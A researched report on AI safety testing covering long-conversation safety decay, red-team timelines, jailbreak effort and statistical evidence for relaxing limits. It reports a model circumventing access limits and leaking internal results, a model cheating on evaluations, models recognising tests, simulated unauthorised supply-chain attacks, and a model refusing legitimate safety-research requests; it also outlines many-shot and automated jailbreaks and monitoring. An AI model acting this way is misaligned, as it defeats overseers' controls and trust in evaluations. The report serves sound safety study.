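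Other benchmarks also found that models became less safe as conversations got longer. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical safety in Japanese, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 to 5.5 over three turns. *SafeMT* (2025) found more harmful replies in longer conversations with models that handle images as well as text, although reminding the models of the safety policy during the conversation helped.

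Long inputs are a safety problem even in short conversations. *LongSafety* (2025) tested 16 models on tasks averaging 5,424 words, and most responded safely less than 55% of the time. A model's safety on short inputs also poorly predicted its safety on long ones.

Longer contexts make some models refuse harmful tasks less often and others more often. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents harmful tasks and added up to 200,000 tokens of other text, and sometimes more. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. Its abstract reports a fall to 10%, while its results section reports a fall by half. GPT-5 kept refusing most harmful tasks as the text got longer.

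Some of those refusals may have had nothing to do with safety. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range, so it was getting worse in general. A developer that looked only at the refusal rate could have mistaken a model that had stopped working properly for a safer one. The effect also differs between models, as Grok's opposite results show, so a developer can't rely on another company's finding about a safe length.

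In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that violates its safeguards.

OpenAI did not announce a turn limit in response. ChatGPT already suggested breaks during very long sessions, and the company said it was strengthening the safeguards. Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described a new test set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations.

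OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that a further update had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. A model that is already 95% reliable cannot improve by 50%, so the two figures must come from different tests. OpenAI designed and ran both, and without the May test's starting score it is hard to tell how often the updated model still fails.

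A request can look harmless by itself but alarming after what the user wrote an hour earlier. If a turn limit forces the user to start a new conversation, the model loses those warning signs along with the irrelevant text. In its May update, OpenAI also addressed this problem by having a model write short notes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them in later conversations only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. A developer that resets conversations for safety would need something similar for users in distress.

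### From long conversations to long tasks

An agent working alone may go for hours without a message from the user, so a turn limit doesn't restrain it much. OpenAI met this problem in 2026 with an internal model designed to work for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. During one evaluation, it spent an hour finding a way around the limits on its access to the outside world, then published results it was supposed to share only inside the company.

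OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. The model was in limited, monitored use inside the company, so OpenAI was able to pause access. It then built new tests from the incidents. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this one to do better. Most importantly, it added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work for a person to check. A system that approves actions one at a time can miss a harmful plan whose individual steps all look acceptable.

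Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. This was a fairly weak test because, as the company noted, a model doesn't always repeat its mistake in a replay. OpenAI restored only limited internal access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks. The first safeguards interrupted users too often, so the company kept adjusting them.

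OpenAI did not say how long the pause lasted, but it did say that the pause ended because the company had changed the model, added monitoring and tested both against known failures. Microsoft's approach in 2023 was cruder because it used session length as a proxy for risk. A monitor that can stop a bad session after three turns and let a good one run for 300 is more useful, provided it works.

### Safety or cost?

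Bing's session and daily caps probably had different purposes. The session cap was a sensible response to replies going wrong in long conversations, because clearing a conversation after five turns removes the earlier text that causes the problem. The daily cap didn't help with this, since a user's tenth session starts with no earlier text, just like the first. A Microsoft executive said in March 2023 that users would run out of daily turns only if they were "scraping or something", meaning collecting replies automatically. gHacks guessed that server load was one reason for keeping the daily cap, because Bing Chat still had slowdowns and errors.

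The session cap would have saved computing power too. Suppose all messages are the same length and the software processes the whole conversation again for each reply. The first reply requires one unit of input, the second two, and so on. A session of 30 turns then needs 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 units, while splitting those turns into six sessions of five needs 6 × 15 = 90. A provider can reduce the difference by storing intermediate results or dropping the oldest messages. Microsoft did not mention cost when it explained the session cap, and its account of the fault is believable, but we can't rule out that cost made a low cap more attractive.

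Context windows have been limited mostly because long ones were difficult and expensive to build. In its standard form, attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the input roughly quadruples that part of the computation. Hadeliya and colleagues trace the window's growth from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to 2 million in Grok 4 Fast, and credit better ways of representing word positions and computing attention.

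The short windows did offer some protection, even if nobody intended it. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) described a jailbreak that fits a large amount of specially arranged text into one prompt. Beyond a certain point, the safeguards failed more often as the amount of this text increased. A long window has room for that much text, and by then some windows had grown from about 4,000 tokens to a million or more. Anthropic called a shorter window the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but it preferred a solution that would let users keep the benefits of long inputs. One alternative reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one case. A turn limit would not have helped, because a single message can fill the window.

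Users can sometimes guess the purpose of a length limit from how the company treats it. If customers can remove the limit by paying more, it is probably there to control costs. If the company raises it soon after fixing a fault that occurs in long sessions, as Microsoft did, safety or quality is a more likely explanation. Many limits will serve both purposes, so a developer may still have a financial reason to keep the limit after finishing its safety work.

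### A test plan for doubling a limit

Suppose a developer has capped conversations at 10 turns and wants to allow 20. Ordinary use under the cap has produced no evidence about turns 11 to 20, so the developer has to generate that evidence. A reasonable plan, borrowing from the work above, would go as follows.

1. Decide in advance what counts as a failure, and measure the failure rate at each turn as well as for whole conversations. If 0.1% of replies fail regardless of length, doubling the cap raises the chance of at least one failure in a full-length conversation from about 1% to about 2%. If the rate triples after the tenth turn, the chance is about 3.9%. Only the turn-by-turn figures show whether the model is deteriorating or users are simply getting more replies.

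2. Put the same requests to the model in a fresh conversation and at turns 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30. The fresh conversation separates the effect of length from the difficulty of the request. The developer should go past the new cap because performance can collapse suddenly. Grok 4 Fast's did so between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and tests at 50,000 alone would have missed it.

3. Use several kinds of long conversation, including ordinary work, a persistent attacker, a user whose distress emerges gradually, and replays of past incidents. Some should contain very long documents, since 20 turns can hold a few hundred words or a few hundred thousand. Microsoft automated part of this for Bing by having one model play the user and another label the results, after checking that its labels agreed well with those of human reviewers.

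4. Give outside testers the 20-turn version while everyone else stays at ten, then extend it to a small share of ordinary users. This trial should end after a set number of long conversations, not a set number of days. On Bing's figures, with two messages to a turn, fewer than 2% of conversations would reach the 20th turn, so a trial with 10,000 conversations would yield fewer than 200 of full length. How many the developer needs depends on how rare a failure it wants to rule out.

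5. Raise the cap for everyone, with a monitor that reviews whole conversations, and keep the old cap ready. The developer should already have chosen the failure rate at which it will go back. It should also count how often the monitor stops harmless conversations, because a longer limit is of little use if false alarms keep ending the session.

6. Repeat the tests after any substantial change to the model, its instructions or its filters. Microsoft updated its measurements whenever it changed Bing or its safeguards.

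Smaller steps reduce the risk at each stage but require more rounds of testing. Microsoft raised its limit from 10 turns to 15 and then to 20, which let it learn from real conversations of 15 turns before allowing longer ones. It left 12 days between those two steps. With millions of users, that could be plenty of time to collect long conversations, but a product with a few thousand customers might need months.

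If the failure rate climbs after the tenth turn, keeping the cap at ten for another month won't lower that rate. The developer could repeat the safety instructions during the conversation, train the model on longer exchanges, or fix whatever the failures have in common, and then run the same tests again.

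## How much time do red teams need, and how much do they get?

Outside red teams have typically had about a week with a new model before launch, in cases where developers or testers have published the figures. A week may be plenty, since an expert can break some safeguards in an afternoon, but it is much too short if the testers first have to work out how to test the model.

### The stages of a red-team exercise

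A red-team exercise has roughly six stages. The tester gets access and sets up, then designs the tests, attacks the model and analyses the results. The developer then fixes the faults, and somebody tests the model again.

Setting up access for a red team involves more than providing a login. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, received the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual refusals), a view of the model's unedited reasoning, a setup guide, and answers to questions about risk. Finding the right people can take even longer. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The blogger compiled this list with an AI model and only spot-checked it, but it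 quotes the system cards, the testing reports that developers publish with their models.

The best figure for test design comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests new models. The institute spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions that a model uses in hacking tests. The model's score on the practice tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and the best setup reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unimproved setup needed. A tester who skipped this work would have underestimated the model. The institute can reuse much of the work on later models, so it doesn't need to set aside two weeks in every testing window.

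Attacking a safeguard can take minutes or hours. Finding out what an agent can do takes longer, because the model needs time to work. One UK AISI test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take an expert 20 hours. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 completed this test in one of ten attempts. In OpenAI's most open-ended hacking test, the model worked for several days at a time. A tester with enough computers can run ten attempts at once but can't shorten an attempt by splitting it up, because each step depends on the one before. The minimum time needed for testing will rise as models work for longer on their own.

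Analyzing the results of a red-team test can be harder than carrying out the attack. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. Another week of the same tests would probably not have helped much, since the tests themselves needed changing.

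Developers can fix some faults very quickly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of UK AISI, found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together let an attack succeed about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Other faults need deeper changes. When CAISI and UK AISI attacked the filters on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic had to change the filters' design as well as adjust them. Fable 5's new classifier took Anthropic up to 19 days, though Anthropic may have spent some of that time negotiating with the US government.

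Retesting is the last step, so a fixed launch date cuts into it before anything else. In April 2026, UK AISI found a technique that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI reported that the final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks that other outside testers had found and verified. That is useful evidence about those jailbreaks, but UK AISI's technique most needed retesting.

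A result can also be out of date before it is published if the released model differs from the version tested. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested two versions of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the released one, and planned to repeat its tests afterwards. According to Anthropic, UK AISI tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic ran its own comparison and said only that it expected UK AISI to find the same thing.

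### What more people and automation can speed up

Extra people help most with attacking the model, because each can pursue a different idea. Microsoft put more than 70 experts on GPT-5 for several weeks, according to miclchen, who points out that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and not an independent tester. Extra people help less with a repair that requires retraining the model, and they can't shorten a two-day test run.

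A developer can also recruit more attackers without delaying the launch. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI offered rewards to selected researchers who could find a single jailbreak that got the released model to complete a whole set of biology challenges. This gives outsiders more time, although users have the model while the researchers search.

Automation lets a small team try far more attacks. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star, describes how UK AISI's red team responded when an AI system refused a request for dangerous instructions. The team used its own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts, and the system eventually complied. A person typing one prompt a minute would need more than 16 hours to send a thousand.

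AI models can run whole conversations as well. For its audit of Opus 4.5, Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model conduct about 1,800 investigations per model and score the results. If a person needed 15 minutes for each investigation (a guess, and probably a low one), the work for one model would take 450 hours, or about 11 weeks full-time. Anthropic later replayed 9,000 real coding requests from its staff to see whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage any of them, and found no sabotage.

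Cheap tests marked by a model are only as reliable as its marking. Anthropic checked whether its models mark more leniently when they believe a Claude model produced the work. Sonnet 4.5 did, and it had scored the Opus 4.5 audit, so those scores may be too lenient. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were barely more lenient, by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

Models sometimes also refuse to help design new tests. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to write software that would make test questions indistinguishable from real use to a model. Opus 4.6 refused on the grounds that this would undermine safety testing. But it refused 14% of a set of reasonable requests for help with safety research, down from about 60% for the Claude 4.5 models.

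Testers can also save time by ending a test early. The UK AI Security Institute has published a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough and continues where uncertainty is still high. The tool only shortens tests that already exist. Finding dangers that nobody has thought to test for still depends mostly on people who know the subject.

### How long experts need to break a safeguard

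A universal jailbreak is a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. UK AISI has found one in every system it has tested, so the useful question is how much effort it takes to find one.

The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed about 10 minutes to break the first model's safeguards and over seven hours to break the second's, roughly 40 times as long. The institute attributes such improvements to extra layers of safeguards, including filters that monitor conversations as they happen.

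The comparison involves two models and one team. A publicly known technique worked on the first model, while the second required a new one. Seven hours is therefore how long the team took to invent an attack. Anyone who later obtained that attack could presumably use it much faster, but the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to invent something similar.

In 2026, OpenAI reported that UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. The Star also reports that breaking the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot took about six hours, and is probably describing the same test. The drop from seven hours in the biology test to six here doesn't show that safeguards got worse, because the requests and the models were different. Six hours may even be an improvement for cybersecurity, since UK AISI had earlier found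 that jailbreaks outside biology were often much easier to find.

Protection also varies a great deal between developers. Basic, widely available techniques broke some recent models, while others took specialists many hours to break. More capable models aren't reliably harder to break. In a public competition, the institute found almost no relationship between a model's score on a difficult science test and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). A developer that wants to loosen a biology block should therefore test how long the biology safeguards hold on that particular model, and test again before loosening anything else.

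These figures count hours of expert work, so they don't translate directly into calendar days. Seven hours fits easily into a one-week window, but if safeguards improved by another factor of 40, one expert would need about 280 hours, or 35 working days. Five experts pursuing separate ideas might finish in seven working days, which would leave no time for analysis, fixes or retesting in a typical window. Tests need to get longer as safeguards improve, or testers will run out of time before they can tell how good the safeguards are.

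### How long outside testers get

The table lists the testing windows with a published length, plus one recent test whose length was not published. Where miclchen is the only source for a length, the figure comes from that list's quotations of system cards and testers' reports.

| Model and release | Outside tester | Testing window | Source for the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
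| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | METR |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | OpenAI; miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Anthropic |
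| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US CAISI | A week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI | A week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not given in METR's report | METR |

Seven of the twelve known testing windows lasted a week or less, and another two lasted eight days. Only METR had longer windows, each time with an OpenAI model. The two figures for o3 agree if OpenAI counted working days, since 15 working days are three weeks. The tests in the table may not be typical, because it includes only those whose length somebody published.

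Three weeks of access still leaves little time to act on the results. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model six days later. If METR had found something that required retraining, OpenAI would have had to postpone the launch. METR's access to GPT-5 is the only case in the table that comes close to the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice suggests.

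The shorter windows produced weaker conclusions. After six days with o1-preview, METR found that the model did not exceed the best public models on its tests, but could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities. After eight days with GPT-5.5, SecureBio found that the model consistently recognised high-risk biology questions and declined to give practical help. But SecureBio did not systematically test whether a jailbreak could get around this, apparently because it lacked time, so it remained unsure what a highly motivated user could achieve.

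Outsiders have continued to test newer models since June 2026. Anthropic reported that METR examined Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before release, and that METR's findings fit Anthropic's view that the model is still well below the company's human engineers at automating AI research. UK AISI tried Opus 5 on its simulated networks, according to Anthropic. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also lists a September report on Opus 5.5, made in partnership with Anthropic.

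A longer window before launch would not solve every problem. GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed well behaved, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. METR thinks testers can't tell whether a model is well behaved or hiding its misbehaviour from a traditional pre-launch test, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

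METR now proposes to study a developer's internal incidents and whether that developer's agents could do serious harm inside the company without anyone catching them. It held risk assessment exercises from February to March and from August to October 2026. This kind of work doesn't have to fit between finishing a model and launching it, so it seems a better way to get more time than asking for another week before every release.

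### From six months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from six months for GPT-4 to just days for some testers. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests.

Other evidence supports the claim that testing time has shrunk. OpenAI began recruiting red teamers for GPT-4 seven months before launch, and red teamers had about two and a half months with versions of GPT-4o before its release in May 2024, according to miclchen. But some testers had more than "days". METR spent about three weeks on o3, which OpenAI released the same month the Financial Times article appeared.

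OpenAI's defence is partly reasonable. The people who tested GPT-4 had to invent many of their methods, and they presumably spent part of those two months learning what to look for. Today's testers start with thousands of questions and working software, so they can repeat in a few days work that once took much longer.

The two-month claim is more worrying for dangerous abilities that existing tests don't cover. No window in the table comes near two months. A tester may find such an ability only after weeks of getting to know the model, and automated tests won't help until somebody has turned the discovery into a test. The claim comes from one unnamed person and doesn't specify which capabilities took so long, so we can't use it to estimate how often this happens. It is still a reason for developers to keep red teaming after a restricted release, as OpenAI promised to do with GPT-5.6.

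### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Opus 4.6

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that their developers don't want. Anthropic gave it an early version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second early version two days later. Anthropic released the model publicly on 5 February.

Apollo's preliminary tests found no glaring misalignment, but the model often said it thought it was being tested, and it might have behaved well for that reason. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time to develop. So it gave no formal assessment and asked readers not to treat its work as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

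Apollo needed new tests that Opus 4.6 couldn't recognise so easily, and twelve days was too short to build them. More days with the same tests would not have helped.

UK AISI tested the same model in three working days and found no attempts to sabotage safety research. The model mentioned being in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for its two predecessors. According to Anthropic's report at the time, the institute had already tested Opus 4.5 for the same kind of sabotage the previous November, using software it had developed to make its tests resemble real coding work. Much of its design work was therefore presumably finished before the three days began.

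Even so, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. When UK AISI showed Opus 4.6 two conversations and asked which was the test, the model chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. The institute acknowledged that this complicated its result.

This problem is likely to recur. Apollo did assess GPT-5.5 in April, and found no evidence that it posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophe from scheming than earlier models. But OpenAI reported that the model showed clear signs of suspecting it was being tested in 22.1% of samples, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for one of GPT-5.3 Codex. A set of tests that takes months to build may be useful for only a few model generations. Testers therefore need funding and access between releases, when they can build the next set without a launch deadline.

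### The interruption of UK testing in autumn 2026

A government can also take away testers' time with a model. According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, Politico reported on 24 September 2026 that the White House had asked the two companies to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before sharing them with partners.

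A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account Business Standard carried in *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government played down the effect and said that UK AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies. But Anthropic had already withheld its latest Mythos model from the institute without saying why. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

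The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had since reversed its request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it.

The reports of the request and its reversal were 17 days apart, which is longer than most of the windows in the table. A pause of this length could therefore have taken up the institute's entire time for testing a new model. The US asked for a delay rather than a permanent ban, but if a developer launches before the delay ends, the institute still can't test the model before launch.

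CAISI could still test the models, though it might not have found the same things. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both tested GPT-5.5's hacking abilities before launch, but according to OpenAI, only UK AISI attacked the safeguards, and it broke them. On 28 September, during the dispute, UK AISI published results showing that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

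Requiring an American review first would also make the two institutes work one after the other. CAISI had a week with Opus 4.5 and UK AISI had eight days. Those reviews would take eight days in total if they ran at the same time, but 15 if they ran back to back. With sequential reviews, a developer would have to postpone its launch by a week or release the model before the second institute had finished.

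## How much clean testing justifies loosening a restriction?

When a red team or a user trial finds no failures, the strength of that evidence depends on how many tests were run and how rare a failure the developer is worried about. A few thousand clean conversations are good evidence against a fault that appears once in a hundred conversations, but almost no evidence against one that appears once in a million. A popular chatbot can hold a million conversations in a day, so even a fault that rare could appear daily.

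### The rule of three

Suppose conversations fail independently, each with probability *p*. The chance of *n* clean conversations in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for small *p* gives *np* ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication and are tempted to call its risk zero. The rule is stated there for samples larger than 30.

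After 3,000 clean conversations, the bound is 0.1%. At a million conversations a day, that still allows up to 1,000 failures daily. The last column of the table assumes a trial in which 10,000 users each hold five conversations a day.

| Clean conversations | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows per million conversations | Length of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.4 hours |
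| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 14 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 6 days |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 | 60 days |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 600 days |

The bound is a pessimistic limit, not a best guess, since the true rate might be far lower or even zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds in later calculations to be conservative may lead to worse decisions. For example, a developer that compares two safeguards by their bounds will favour whichever it has tested more, even if it has good reasons to think the other is safer.

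In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applied the rule to public safety benchmarks. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a perfect score puts an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, or about one in 174. A model that fails once in a thousand prompts would still get a perfect score 59% of the time.

Kaur also calculated how much a clean run should change the beliefs of someone unsure which of two failure rates is correct, where one is half the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run on 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies them by only 1.3. So a test large enough to provide strong evidence about a common harm can be nearly useless for a rare one.

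The amount of testing should also depend on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. Kaur calculates that the developer would then need 915 clean prompts if the worrying failure rate is 1%, but 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

### What a limited release adds

Users of a limited release can hold three million ordinary conversations, which no red team can do. The release therefore provides evidence about rare failures that the developer could hardly get any other way, but it also exposes those users to whatever failures remain.

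If the model fails once in 100,000 conversations, the 10,000 users in the trial will together run into a failure about every two days. The developer will very probably learn within a week that the model misses a target of one in a million. A full release, with a million conversations a day, would collect the same evidence faster, reaching three million conversations in three days. But the smaller release limits the damage while the developer notices the problem and responds. If the model fails once in 10,000 conversations and the developer takes a week to respond, the limited release causes 35 failures and the full release causes 700.

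A clean record is also hard to achieve. A model that fails once in a million conversations has only a 5% chance of getting through three million without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need to fail no more than about once in 28 million. A developer that insists on zero failures will therefore keep many restrictions on models that already meet its target. It could instead plan from the start to tolerate one failure, which would require about 4.7 million conversations, or 95 days.

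Another problem is that the same people supply all the conversations. In the 60-day trial, each user holds 300 conversations, and a person who uses a chatbot for tax questions will mostly keep asking about tax. Kaur uses a standard correction for this, dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of tests per group and ρ is how strongly results within a group correlate. Even if ρ is only 0.01, the three million conversations count as only about 750,000 independent ones, and the bound rises to four in a million. The correction is approximate, and nobody knows the right ρ for rare failures. The developer could reduce the problem by inviting new users every week.

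### Clean records and missed failures

All of this assumes the developer notices every failure. If its monitoring catches only one in ten, three million conversations without an alarm bound the true failure rate at one in 100,000. The developer would need 30 million conversations to bound it at one in a million, which would take the 10,000 users 600 days. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects whenever they report none. This matters at least as much for AI misuse, because a person who got dangerous help from a chatbot has no reason to report it.

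The developer also has to decide what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) forecasts incidents by multiplying a model's failure rate by its expected number of queries, and shows that the forecast changes with the definition of failure.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor that can stop a self-driving car. It can fail by stopping the car needlessly or by missing a danger. They found that records that don't distinguish the two failures can support "dangerously optimistic" claims about reliability, even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. A chatbot filter can fail in the same two ways, so its log should separate false refusals from harmful answers.

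### How quickly to widen access

A developer may care less about the exact rate of very serious failures than about whether the next stage will pass without one. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) works out how much future operation a clean record can support. The paper was written with self-driving cars in mind, but its mathematics requires only independent trials with a constant failure rate.

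Bishop and colleagues start with the assessor's confidence, before the trial, that the system has no relevant fault. They then make the least favourable assumption about everything else. If the assessor's initial confidence is 92%, a trial without failures supports 95% confidence that the system will keep running without failure for up to five times as long as the trial. They call this further period the confidence horizon.

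After three million clean conversations, the horizon would be 15 million. A developer that then opened the model to a million conversations a day would use this up in 15 days. If those conversations were also clean, the record would be 18 million conversations long and the horizon 90 million, enough for another 90 days. The waiting periods could grow quickly, as long as nothing went wrong.

However, hardly anyone should be 92% confident that a language model has no dangerous fault, given that UK AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested. If the assessor starts at 50%, the horizon is a fifth as long as the record. Three million clean conversations would then support 600,000 more, a number the full release would reach in about 14 hours. The method is still useful because it makes the developer state how much of its confidence comes from the trial and how much it had beforehand.

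### Attackers search

The rule of three works for users who run into failures by accident. An attacker looks for failures deliberately and builds on whatever works. A skilled attacker might need only an afternoon to find a weakness that ordinary users would never encounter in a billion conversations.

For attackers, hours of effort are therefore a better measure than numbers of prompts. In the simplest model, a team that hasn't yet succeeded has the same chance of success in every hour. If success takes *m* hours on average, the chance of success within *t* hours is

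1 − e^(−*t*/*m*).

A search of 160 expert hours, or four weeks of work by one person, will almost surely find a weakness that takes seven hours to find on average. UK AISI needed about that long for the stronger of the two biology safeguards it compared. If a weakness takes 1,000 hours to find on average, the same search has about a 15% chance of finding it.

By a version of the rule of three, if testers search for *t* hours and find nothing, the 95% lower bound on the average time needed to succeed is about *t*/3. A search of 160 hours therefore supports a claim that the average is at least 53 hours. To support a claim of at least 1,000 hours, the developer would need about 3,000 hours of unsuccessful searching, or 19 experts working for four weeks each.

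A weakness that takes an expert an average of 1,000 hours to find can be found quickly if enough people look for it. Suppose 1,000 hobbyists each spend two hours a week attacking a new model, and each is a tenth as productive as an expert. Their combined effort equals 200 expert hours a week, so they would find the weakness in five weeks on average. Whoever found it could then tell everyone else.

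The constant chance of success is a simplification. Testers usually try their best ideas first, so the chance may fall over time, but it may also rise as they learn how the safeguards work. More testing by the same team will not reveal a weakness that the team would never think of, which is a reason to hire a second team with different methods instead of paying the first one for longer. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that there are too many possible inputs for this kind of testing ever to establish that a model will not behave catastrophically.

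A team's failure to break a model is evidence that the model is safe if the team is good at telling weak models from strong ones. In Kaur's example, a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Benchmark testing would take about 4,400 clean prompts to reduce the odds as much, for a failure rate of one in a thousand. But if the team also breaks 85% of acceptable models, its failure reduces the odds by only a third. Kaur therefore recommends first trying the team on a model with a known weakness. How often the team breaks acceptable models is harder to measure, especially if nobody has an example of one.

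Kaur also warns against counting each prompt in such a search as a separate test. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has made one attempt. A second attempt requires someone else to start from the beginning.

### Why each fix restarts part of the clock

Suppose the experts break a safeguard after 40 hours, the developer fixes it, and they find nothing in the remaining 120 hours. Only those 120 hours tested the fixed version, so the lower bound on the average time needed to break it is 40 hours, not the 53 you would get by counting all 160. Finding one weakness is also a reason to expect others.

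How much of the earlier evidence still applies depends on what the developer changed. If it added a rule to a filter, most of the evidence about the model's ordinary answers still applies, but the developer needs to repeat the attack and check for new false refusals. If it retrained the model, any answer could have changed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that when a self-driving car's machine-learned core changes, so does the set of mistakes that a separate safety system has to catch. For the same reason, an unchanged filter with a clean record on one model may do worse on its successor.

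*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a self-driving car's old record might still count after a change in where it operates. The assessor starts 80% confident that the car meets its target. After 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, that confidence rises to 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it only to about 89.9%, even though the new setting has fewer adverse conditions than the old one. More old evidence would add very little.

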